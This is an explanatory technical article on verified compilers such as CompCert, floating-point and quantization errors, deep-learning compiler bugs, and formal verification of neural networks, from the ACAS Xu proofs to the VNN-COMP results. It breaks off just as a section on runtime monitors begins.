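A C function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255 should return 0, but the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled one into code that returns 1. An engineer could use Frama-C to prove, correctly, that the function always returns 0. But that proof covers only the C program, and the processor runs the instructions the compiler generates. Xavier Leroy's *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) warns that a compiler bug can invalidate all the guarantees engineers get from proofs about source code. Engineers can accept this risk, which makes the compiler part of the trusted base, or use a compiler that comes with its own proof.

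### What CompCert guarantees

CompCert, which Leroy's article describes, is such a compiler, written mostly in Coq. Its main theorem is semantic preservation, which means that compiled code does only what its source program allows. Blazy's slides on CompCert state it as a formula:

`compiler S = OK C → execSource S b → execTarget C b`

Under CompCert's correctness theorem, if the compiler accepts the source program *S* and produces the code *C*, and *S* executes with behaviour *b*, then *C* also executes with behaviour *b*. A behaviour records whether the program ends or runs forever, and which events an outside observer would see. These events are calls to external functions and accesses to volatile variables, which C programmers use for hardware registers. The theorem allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it.

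Suppose the dishwasher's program turns on the lock and then the pump:

```
LOCK = 1;
PUMP = 1;
```

If both variables are volatile, both writes are events, and the compiled program has to turn the lock on first. If the programmer forgets to declare `LOCK` as volatile, writing to it is not an event, so a compiler could delay that write until after the pump had started and the theorem would still hold. Time is not part of a behaviour either, so a compiled program can satisfy the theorem and still miss a deadline.

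The theorem also requires the source program to have no undefined behaviour. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of operation undefined, such as overflowing a signed integer, and a program that performs one has no defined meaning for the compiler to preserve. Yang and colleagues describe a routine rewrite of Google's Native Client software that made the program shift a 32-bit number by 32 places. Because C does not define the result, the standard allowed the compiler to turn a security check into an instruction that did nothing. CompCert's theorem would not have applied to that program, so engineers need a separate proof that their code has no undefined behaviour.

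### Which parts of CompCert had bugs

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) traced where errors could enter CompCert and two research versions of it. CompCert's correctness proof covers most of the translation, but not its first and last stages.

| Stage | Does the proof cover it? | A bug that developers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the C text | Partly | An array got 3 bytes instead of 4 because of a mistake about variable scope |
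| Translating C to an internal form of assembly | Yes | None known |
| Expanding built-in operations, such as copying memory | No | Wrong code on four kinds of processor |
| Printing the assembly code | No | A research version printed "nand" instructions as "and" |
| Assembling and linking | No | These are separate programs |

The trusted base also includes the description of the processor, which for three processor families omitted some registers that certain built-in operations overwrite. Monniaux and Boulmé think that none of these errors led to wrong code, because CompCert happened not to keep lasting data in those registers. But someone could have added an optimization that kept such data there, completed its proof, and still had a compiler that generates wrong code. Fonseca and colleagues found the same kind of specification error in distributed systems.

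Coq itself had, on average, one critical bug a year. Monniaux and Boulmé consider it very unlikely that anyone would accidentally prove something false about CompCert because of such a bug, and they know of no case where this happened.

Yang and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Each generated program avoids undefined behaviour and prints a single number that summarizes its calculations. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If two numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and with three or more compilers a majority vote usually shows which. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several that engineers routinely use for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

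Csmith at first found wrong-code errors in CompCert too, but they came from its unproved parts. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could no longer find such errors in the version then under development. The testers found it striking that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle stages of every other compiler, where most optimization takes place. This is better evidence than most comparisons of verified and unverified software, because Csmith tested all the compilers with the same programs. It does not cover floating-point arithmetic, which most neural networks use, because Csmith did not generate it at the time.

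A verified compiler can make different assumptions about the source language than the tool used to prove the program correct. Gernot Heiser, lead designer of the verified operating-system kernel seL4, argued against using CompCert for this reason. He could not be certain that its assumptions about C matched those in his team's proofs, so he preferred to compile with GCC and check the result. CompCert's assumptions might also differ from Q's.

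### A reactor-protection toolchain

Sandia's engineers list CompCert as the link from C to binary in their chain of proofs, but it is not public whether any weapon runs code compiled with it. The nuclear power industry is more open about its use of the compiler. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome uses CompCert to compile code for a system that shuts down civil reactors in an emergency.

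Framatome's control engineers do not write C. They draw a diagram that connects ready-made blocks such as adders, switches and delays. A code generator turns the diagram into C, and CompCert compiles that. The proof of CompCert does not cover the generator, so Framatome wrote a separate program that compares each diagram with its generated code. This program checks that:

- every block in the diagram appears in the code, and no others do
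- every connection matches, and there are no extra ones
- the code runs each block after the blocks that supply its inputs

The third check has to allow any order that respects the connections, because a diagram does not specify which of two unrelated blocks runs first. If the connections form a loop, each block in it would have to run before itself. Such loops contain a delay block, whose output comes from the previous cycle, and the checker breaks the loop there.

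The checker shares no source code with the generator, because a mistake in shared code could hide an error from the checker. This method, called translation validation, proves that one output matches one diagram, not that the generator is correct in general. That is enough for a reactor, which runs only the checked output. The check does not cover the blocks themselves, so Framatome qualifies its library of more than 100 block types separately.

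The generated code spends much of its time copying small groups of signals. CompCert copied each group separately and used unproved code to expand each copy into instructions. Monniaux and Boulmé reported that this expansion stage produced wrong code on four kinds of processor. Berard's team changed a research version of CompCert to merge adjacent copies. An unproved program selects copies to merge, and a proved checker accepts or rejects each selection. A proved step then splits the merged copies into single instructions, leaving only a simple one-to-one translation to trust without proof.

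On 82 processors running a real safety system's specification, the functions that copy input signals ran 1.64 times as fast on average. Rearranging the variables in the generated code raised the average speedup to 1.90. Framatome still has some practical and administrative work to do before it can adopt the changes. Berard and Kreckel do not expect certified compilation to replace testing of the complete system. They think its main benefits are that it justifies relying on model checking of the diagrams and makes later small changes easier to approve.

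### Sandia's work on threads

CompCert's theorem covers single-threaded programs. *Correct Compilation of Concurrent C Code* (Bender, 2024) presents a method Sandia developed for extending the theorem to programs with several threads that run at the same time and share memory.

For each stage of the compiler, CompCert's proof shows that whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program can take matching steps. Users need the reverse, that the compiled program never does anything the source program could not do. With one thread, the first claim implies the second, because the compiled program has only one possible next step once its inputs are fixed. With several threads, it may have many possible next steps, so the first claim no longer implies the second. For example, a compiled program that could print 1, 2 or 3 would match every step of a source program that could print only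 1 or 2, but it would be wrong because the source program could never print 3.

Suppose that *x* and *y* both start at 0 and two threads run:

```
thread 1:  x = 1; print(y);
thread 2:  y = 1; print(x);
```

If the threads take turns, at least one of them prints 1. But common x86 processors allow a thread to read one location before its earlier write to another location has taken effect, so both threads can print 0. A compiler for these processors may therefore also reorder such a write and read.

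Bender's solution is to randomly choose a list of upcoming memory events first, including which write each read will see, and then have the threads follow it. Given the list, each thread again has only one possible next step, so the existing single-thread proofs apply. Anyone who writes an optimization that reorders memory accesses must also supply a function that converts the compiled program's list into one for the source program. For the swap above, the function swaps the two events back.

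Bender's theorems show that a single-thread proof with such a function extends to the whole program. Rocq has checked them, but for a small example language whose only operations are reading, writing, printing, taking input and starting threads. Bender had not yet tried the method on CompCert's real stages. The method requires every optimization to look at a limited number of memory events at a time, so it excludes one that could move a read past an unlimited number of writes. It also needs more work to handle memory that belongs to a single thread, such as a function's local variables. The report presents this as general compiler research and does not mention a controller that needs it.

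### From a trained network to a device

Developers usually train a neural network in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and a deep-learning compiler translates it for a particular processor. C has a written standard, so CompCert's developers could define what it means to preserve a program's behaviour. For a neural network, what counts as the same behaviour depends on the compilation step.

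| Step | What changes | What "same behaviour" would have to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Export | The framework writes the network's operations and weights to a file | The same operations with the same connections and exactly the same weights |
| Graph rewriting | The compiler merges, reorders or removes operations | The same output bits, or outputs within a stated distance |
| Quantization | Small integers replace the weights | Outputs within a stated distance for every allowed input, or the same requirements still met |
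| Hardware kernels | Fast routines do the arithmetic in parallel | A result within a stated distance, whatever order the processor adds in |

Export is closest to Framatome's problem. A network without feedback is also a diagram of blocks, so a similar checker could compare the exported file with the original, operation by operation. But this structural check would miss differences in how the two versions define an operation. For example, when averaging neighbouring pixels near the edge of an image, one version might count the missing pixels as zeros and the other might leave them out.

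The other three steps change the arithmetic, and ordinary algebra is a poor guide to what happens then.

### Why a proof over real numbers can fail

Suppose the dishwasher has a tiny network that stops the pump when water leaks. A sensor gives a reading *x* between 0 and 1. The first unit adds 1 to *x* and applies ReLU, and the second subtracts 1 from the result. The pump stops if the final score is above zero.

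Any leak, however small, must stop the pump. The proof over the real numbers is short. Since *x* + 1 is positive, ReLU leaves it unchanged, and the score is (*x* + 1) − 1 = *x*, which is positive whenever there is a leak.

The device uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the next such number after 1 is about 1.00000012. If *x* is 0.00000005, then *x* + 1 rounds to exactly 1, the score is 0, and the pump keeps running. A verification algorithm that worked with real numbers would have proved that this cannot happen.

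A compiler that simplified (*x* + 1) − 1 to *x* would remove the fault here. But the same algebra would also let a compiler introduce the fault by changing *x* + (1 − 1) to (*x* + 1) − 1. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, GCC follows the floating-point standard by default and makes such changes only if the user selects an option such as `-ffast-math`. CompCert defines its basic floating-point operations by the standard, so its theorem requires the compiled program to reproduce the source program's rounding too.

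C compilers may also combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction that rounds once instead of twice. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 × 10 − 1 gives 0 with two roundings and about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ with one, because the stored value of 0.1 is slightly more than a tenth. The single rounding is more accurate, but a program that tests whether the result is above zero would behave differently.

One remedy is to prove the requirement with a margin for rounding error. In the leak detector, the first addition can be wrong by at most about 0.00000006, and the subtraction adds no further error. If the requirement covers only leaks with a reading of at least 0.001, the real-number score is at least 0.001, so the computed score is still positive. As with flipped bits in the weights, the margin has to be larger than the biggest change in the output that rounding can cause.

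Finding that biggest change is itself a research problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *Improving assurance of high-consequence systems using formal methods and automated reasoning* (2025) describes work on automatically calculating a program's worst rounding error over all possible inputs. The laboratory notes that such errors have caused deaths in past systems, and it expects the work to make embedded control systems safer. The work produced Elaenia, an open-source tool that Sandia lists for error analysis of numerical software.

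Worst-case bounds on rounding error grow with the size of the network. When a processor adds *n* numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, the error is at most (*n* − 1) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. The bound holds for every order of addition, so it covers a kernel that splits the sum among parallel units. For 1,000 numbers between −1 and 1, the bound is about 0.06. The actual error is usually far smaller, because individual roundings tend to cancel. But a proof has to use the bound, so a large network may fail the check even if it would never misbehave.

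### Quantization

Quantization makes much bigger changes than floating-point rounding does. If a device stores weights in steps of 0.01, each weight can be off by up to 0.005. For a unit with 100 inputs between −1 and 1, these errors can change the weighted sum by up to 0.5.

Quantization can erase small differences between weights. Suppose a unit computes 1.004*a* − 0.996*b* and applies ReLU. When *a* and *b* are both 1, the result is 0.008 and the unit is on. After quantization both weights are 1.00, so the result is 0 and the unit is off. A proof about the original network carries over only if its margin is larger than all such changes combined, which is hard to achieve after several layers.

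The alternative is to verify the quantized network itself. This is easier in one way, because integer addition is exact and a parallel kernel can add the terms in any order without changing the total, provided that the total fits. The product of two 8-bit integers has a magnitude of at most 16,384, so a 32-bit total can hold the sum of 131,071 such products without overflowing. Rounding returns when the device scales the total down to 8 bits for the next layer. One kernel may round 2.5 to 2 and another to 3, so the proof has to specify the device's rounding rule.

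### Testing deep-learning compilers

Some of the bugs that testers find are unrelated to rounding. *Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies bugs that appear only when a program runs more than once. Deep-learning compilers often compile part of a model when it first runs, then keep the compiled code for later. In one PyTorch case, a program added 6 and 3 and correctly got 9. It then called a second function, with the same code structure, to multiply the same numbers. The compiler reused the code for addition, so the second function returned 9 instead of 18.

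Ge and colleagues collected 26 such cases from public bug reports on PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow. In 17 of them, the compiler reused code after the conditions for using it had changed. In the other nine, the code was still usable but worked with out-of-date values or structures. One compiled model kept using its old weights after someone had loaded new ones. In a controller, this would mean that the device kept running a faulty network after engineers had verified and installed a corrected one.

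They then built a tool, Rondo, that runs models through varied sequences of calls. It compares three results for the same call: one without compilation, one with a freshly started compiler, and one with whatever the compiler has kept from earlier calls. If the third result is wrong but the second is right, the stored state is probably the cause. On 24 common kinds of model in four frameworks, Rondo found 117 bugs, 35 of which depended on earlier calls. The team reported 39 bugs, and developers confirmed 35 and had fixed 18.

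A device that runs code compiled once, before installation, would avoid most stored-state bugs, but the other 82 would remain. The counts do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter a bug, because Rondo searches for unusual compiler behaviour, as Csmith searched for unusual C programs.

Testing a deep-learning compiler is also less clear-cut than testing a C compiler. Each Csmith program has exactly one correct answer, so any difference in output is a bug. When a compiler is allowed to reorder floating-point sums, the tester has to choose how much difference to tolerate, and a bug with a smaller effect will be missed. NNSmith, an earlier tool that generates random valid networks, searches for inputs that avoid exceptional floating-point values, according to Ge and colleagues. Values such as infinity and "not a number" would make outputs hard to compare.

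### What a verified route would need

CompCert's existing theorem could cover a small network. An engineer would write the network as a C program that multiplies, adds and compares, with the weights as constants. CompCert would then preserve every rounding step down to its internal assembly code. ReLU networks suit this well because they need no other operations. A network that uses a function such as the hyperbolic tangent would normally call a mathematical library, and CompCert treats such calls as external events and proves nothing about their results. The engineer would still need a proof about the floating-point program, not the real-number version.

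CompCert's main drawback is slower code. According to its developers, the code it generates runs at about 90 percent of the speed of code from GCC version 4 at GCC's lowest optimization level, on one processor family. That may not matter for a network with a few hundred units, but a large network needs parallel kernels or a dedicated accelerator, which would rule out compiling it with CompCert.

A theorem like CompCert's for a whole deep-learning compiler would need a definition of every operation, including its rounding, and a proof of every rewriting rule. Winter and Boyle's approach of proving each rule once would work here, since compilers apply the same few kinds of rule to many networks. But a rule such as (*x* + 1) − 1 = *x* holds for real numbers and not always for floating-point numbers. Developers would have to drop it, or attach an error bound and track how the bounds add up.

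Translation validation is less demanding because the compiler could remain unproved. Since the weights are fixed, a checker would have to approve only one compiled program per release. To compare that program with the original network, the checker would need a precise description of what the target processor does. Such descriptions exist for the processors that CompCert supports, although Monniaux and Boulmé found errors in them. Work on accelerators is at an earlier stage, and the Sandia team that built Q published a formal model of accelerator programming in 2024.

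## Verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance neural networks

A verified compiler preserves the properties engineers have proved about a network, but they have to prove those properties first. The best-known attempt to do so concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several required properties of prototype networks for the system, and researchers still use the same networks to test their verification tools. These networks are unusually well suited to proof because they are small, have only five inputs each, and replace a table that already set out what the system should advise.

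### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks another aircraft, the intruder, and tells its own aircraft whether to turn. Its designers modelled encounters as a decision problem under uncertainty and solved it in advance, balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. The solution is a table of more than 2 gigabytes that maps each situation to an advisory. Engineers were concerned about fitting it on certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes.

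Seven quantities describe a situation: the distance and direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advisory, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers, and about 13,000 weights.

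Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which accept a continuous range of inputs and might misbehave between the tested points.

### Ten requirements

Katz and colleagues wrote ten requirements and ran their program, Reluplex, on the networks to which each applied.

| | Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
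|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | Held | 8 |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and moving away more slowly, the advisory is not "clear" | 42 | Held | 3 |
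| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
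| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear" | 1 | Held | 6 |

The counterexample to requirement 8 was an input for which the network's output differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Requirement 2 failed on almost every network, but Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so "clear" can score worst even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues may well be right, but no tool can determine whether the requirement is mistaken or the network is faulty.

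The requirements that held are also narrower than they sound. Requirement 3 covers intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, and by then a strong turn would move the aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. The proof shows that the network will not call this situation clear, but it does not cover the earlier moments when a turn could help. Requirement 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of the range of inputs that requirement 7 covers.

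Each requirement also concerns a single advisory. Katz and colleagues deferred the question of whether an aircraft that follows the advisories avoids a collision.

### Two units and two cases

Even a network with two ReLU units shows why these proofs are hard. Take

`y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)`

for *x* between −1 and 1, and suppose the requirement is that *y* never exceeds 1.

The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. Each outputs a value between 0 and 1, so *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it adds the two units' largest outputs even though the first occurs at *x* = 1 and the second at *x* = −1.

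Splitting the problem into two cases gives the exact answer. If *x* is at least 0, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* is at most 0, *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Katz and colleagues use this network as their running example and write that its output always equals its input. By their equations, the output is the absolute value of the input, so an input of −1 gives 1. Their statement is true for inputs from 0 to 1, the only ones their worked example considers. Such a slip is easy to make, which is a good reason to have a computer check statements about networks with hundreds of units.

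Once every unit is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear formula, which standard methods can handle quickly. But the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, on/off combinations. Most of these can never occur, largely because the network has only five inputs. Each of the 50 units in the first layer adds one boundary to the five-dimensional input space, and 50 boundaries can divide that space into at most about 2.4 million regions, far fewer than the roughly 10¹⁵ on/off patterns of 50 units. Later layers subdivide these regions, so the total can still be enormous.

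Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known kind of logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle consists of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can check a clause:

`clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)`

The result is 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for all the clauses shows whether every clause holds. A program that could quickly verify any ReLU network could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle, and nobody has found a way to do that. As with state explosion, this applies to the worst case, and particular networks may be much easier to verify.

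### How the tools avoid most cases

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to search for an input that violates the requirement. It treats the input and output of each ReLU unit as separate variables that may be temporarily inconsistent, and repairs the inconsistencies one at a time. It splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only after trying to repair that unit five times.

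As it runs, Reluplex calculates bounds on each variable. If a unit's input must be positive or must be negative within those bounds, Reluplex doesn't need to split that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10 percent of the units, the rest needed no splitting. Checking Requirement 1 still took about 1.5 million splits.

Newer tools rely more heavily on bounds, and use better ones. Instead of a fixed range for each unit, they use straight lines that depend on the input. For *x* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is never above the line (*x* + 1)/2, and ReLU(−*x*) is never above (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the lines gives

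`y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1`

The *x* terms cancel, which proves the requirement without any split. Fixed ranges could not prove it because they do not record that both units depend on the same *x*.

Lines are not always enough. Consider

`t = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5)`

on the same interval, with the requirement that *t* never exceeds 0.6. The true maximum is 0.5, at *x* = 0.5. The upper line for the first unit is the same as before. The second unit is subtracted, so it needs a lower line, and any line *a*(*x* − 0.5) with a slope *a* between 0 and 1 will do. With a slope of 0, the bound on *t* is 1. The best slope is 0.25, which makes the *x* terms cancel and gives 0.75, still above 0.6.

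So the tool splits the first unit. If *x* is at most 0, both units are off and *t* is 0. If *x* is at least 0, the first unit outputs exactly *x*. The best slope for the second is now 0.5, and

`t ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5`

Both cases meet the requirement, so the proof is finished without splitting the second unit. In a large network, a bound that succeeds early can let the tool skip every combination of the units it has not yet split.

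This combination of splitting and bounding is called branch and bound. The tool α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, searches for the best slopes (the α) and builds the splits into the bounds (the β). It runs on graphics processors, which can bound many cases at once.

### The same networks nine years later

Researchers compare neural network verification tools at an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a requirement and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the requirement or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

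Reluplex took an average of 2 hours and 40 minutes to prove requirement 1 for each network on which it succeeded. In 2026 the French tool PyRAT proved it for all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had run out of time, in 1 to 3 seconds each, excluding startup time. That is several thousand times faster. Better algorithms and faster hardware both contributed, but the figures do not show how much each did.

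The competition's ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. PyRAT, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all of them, so requirement 7 now has an answer too. All three gave the same results: the requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Some failures are not faults in a network, because the benchmark applies the first four requirements to all 45 networks, including some that Katz and colleagues had deliberately left out.

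### What the competitions found

Eight teams entered in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and α,β-CROWN won. It won again in 2026, against 12 other tools. The 2026 problems cover a much wider range than ACAS Xu:

| Benchmark | Weights | Inputs | What the tools had to prove | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
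|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The advisory is right in a given region | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | A controlled system stays safe from every state in a bounded region | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | The estimate is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range | 62 of 62 |
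| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | Predicted power flows break physical limits by no more than a tolerance | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to some or all pixels do not change the label | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same | 123 of 200 |

A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every problem for the largest network but only three in five for transformers less than a thousandth of its size. Difficulty depends more on how far the inputs may vary and on which problems are chosen. The CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks leave out problems that a simple bounding method could prove.

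On the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46 percent, so high overall rates partly reflect easy problems. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems in a set built to include problems it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

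Wrong answers matter more to anyone who wants to rely on a proof. Tools lost 150 points for a wrong answer and gained 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect, which includes cases where a tool claimed a counterexample but failed to supply it properly. Agate had 955 incorrect answers, most of them from a last-minute bug of this kind. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. Vibecheck also came second overall, although its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it in two months.

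The count misses some errors because a claimed proof is harder to check than a claimed counterexample. The organizers can run the network on a counterexample, but they accept a claim that a requirement holds unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, ACT reported proofs of all 200 requirements and received full marks, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems for which they could find a counterexample, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools, so ACT's full marks do not establish that its proofs were right.

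Two benchmarks address this problem. The first contains counterexamples that its designers hid where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the benchmark's 60 problems, and α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was also there. The second benchmark turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their hardness proof. The organizers eventually want tools to supply proofs that an independent program can check, as Coq's kernel checks proofs.

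Rounding makes even counterexamples uncertain. Earlier competitions checked them with a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a requirement while another reported a violation, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If the output violated the requirement only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but its counterexample could not be used against another tool's proof. Rounding also affected Reluplex. Katz and colleagues used floating-point arithmetic for speed and acknowledged that its answers were therefore not guaranteed to be sound.

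### Transformers and language

The proofs about transformers, the kind of network behind language models, cover very small networks. The two vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and three attention heads. Their designers made them narrow and replaced layer normalization, a standard operation, with one that is easier to verify. The networks classify only about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. The requirement is that an image's label stays the same when every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range, a difference too small for a person to notice.

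None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires a proof about a whole language model. They do cite a 2026 preprint from NeuralSAT's developers on bounding methods for GPT models, so researchers have started on the problem.

The text benchmark, safeNLP, shows how far current proofs are from covering a language model. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 ReLU units classifies the list. One version deals with questions about whether a chatbot is a robot, and another with medical queries. For each sentence, the designers generated misspellings and rewordings, turned those into numbers too, and drew the smallest box around them all. The tools had to prove that the small network gives every point in the box the correct label.

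Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems. The requirement held for 418 boxes and failed for 662. These counts don't translate directly into claims about sentences. A proof covers the rewordings that the designers generated, but a different rewording may fall outside the box. A counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence. The language model that produces the numbers also has to be trusted.

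### Where the ACAS Xu specification came from

The designers could write the ten requirements because they already knew what the system should do. Where the table gave the same advisory throughout a region, they could require the networks to give it too.

In principle, engineers could check the networks against the whole table. If each score takes four bytes, a 2-gigabyte table would hold five scores for each of about 100 million situations. If checking each situation took one second, one computer would need about three years, and a few hundred computers would need only days. But the table lists separate points, so someone has to decide which advisories are acceptable between neighbouring points with different advisories. Katz and colleagues report that the networks can sometimes do better than the table because their outputs vary smoothly.

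The table is also an imperfect standard. Its designers calculated it from a model of aircraft behavior and a choice about how many false alerts to tolerate. A network that matched the table perfectly would reproduce any mistake in the model or the choice.

For other control problems, physical equations can take the place of the table. The competition's safety certificates must meet their requirement at every state in a bounded region, not just near known examples. One of the stability benchmarks, however, replaces the equations for a drone's motion with a second small network, so the proof is only as good as that network's approximation.

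### What could be written down for perception

Suppose the dishwasher's maker replaces the door sensor with a camera and a network that decides whether the door is closed. The old proof still shows that the pump never runs unless the controller registers the door as closed, but that signal now comes from the network. To prove that the network is right, an engineer would need a formula that is true of every image of a closed door and false of every other image. Nobody knows how to write one. Such a formula could replace the network, unless it was too large to run, like the ACAS Xu table.

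Engineers therefore write down something weaker.

| Requirement | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to an input do not change the label | Labelled examples | Whether the label was right, and every input that is not close to an example |
| The output obeys a physical limit | Physics | Wrong outputs within the limit |
| More wear never means a longer predicted life | Engineering judgement | How accurate the prediction is |
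| The output matches an older system | That system | Its mistakes, and situations it did not cover |
| The label survives changes produced by a simulator or another network | The simulator | Whether its images resemble real ones |

The first kind, robustness, is the most common in the competition but guarantees little about the physical world. One indoor-vision benchmark requires labels to stay the same under camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. A simplified object-detection benchmark requires at least one of the network's boxes to identify the original object, so a detector that also reported nonexistent objects would pass.

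Training a network to be provably robust can also leave it with many ordinary errors, which a robustness proof does not fix. The 2026 report lists several classifiers trained this way for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The most accurate one on ordinary images gets 85 percent of test images right. For 60 percent, α,β-CROWN could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range would not change the label. When the allowed change is 8/255, a similar network gets only 58 percent right, and the proofs cover 35 percent.

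These requirements also describe changes around one example at a time. Katz and colleagues tried to prove a global version, which compares two copies of a network and requires similar outputs for any two similar inputs. Running two copies of a chip to express "shall not affect" uses the same idea. They succeeded only on small networks. A specification format released in 2026 lets a requirement refer to several networks or several runs of one network. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 problems in two new ACAS Xu benchmarks that use this format, but Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe what those problems required.

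For a network that labels satellite or radar data as a missile launch or a false alarm, engineers could require that the label stay the same under a certain amount of sensor noise, or that the network never report a launch when the measured speed is below some threshold. But they could not write a formula that describes every launch, particularly one that an adversary has disguised.

### What could be written down for advice

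Even labelled examples are scarce for a network that advises a commander. People can agree afterwards whether an image showed a closed door, but they may never agree whether a recommendation was wise, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Past decisions show what commanders did, and two competent commanders might have chosen differently in the same situation.

Some requirements on an adviser can still be written down. For example, its recommendation could be required to come from an approved list, or to stay the same when the same reports arrive in a different order. Other requirements look precise but depend on behavior that has no specification. One example is the rule that the network must never recommend retaliation unless an attack has been confirmed. If "confirmed" is a switch that people set by a fixed procedure outside the network, the rule is an ordinary safety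 property that a tool could in principle check. If the network has to work out from written reports whether an attack has been confirmed, the rule depends on how the network interprets those reports, which has no specification.

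## Runtime monitors: proving the guard around a learned component

Engineers who cannot specify what a neural network should do can sometimes still specify what the machine it controls must never do. For example, they can define a boundary that an aircraft must not cross without having a formula for a good flight path. They can then leave the network unverified and prove the correctness of a small guard that overrides it.

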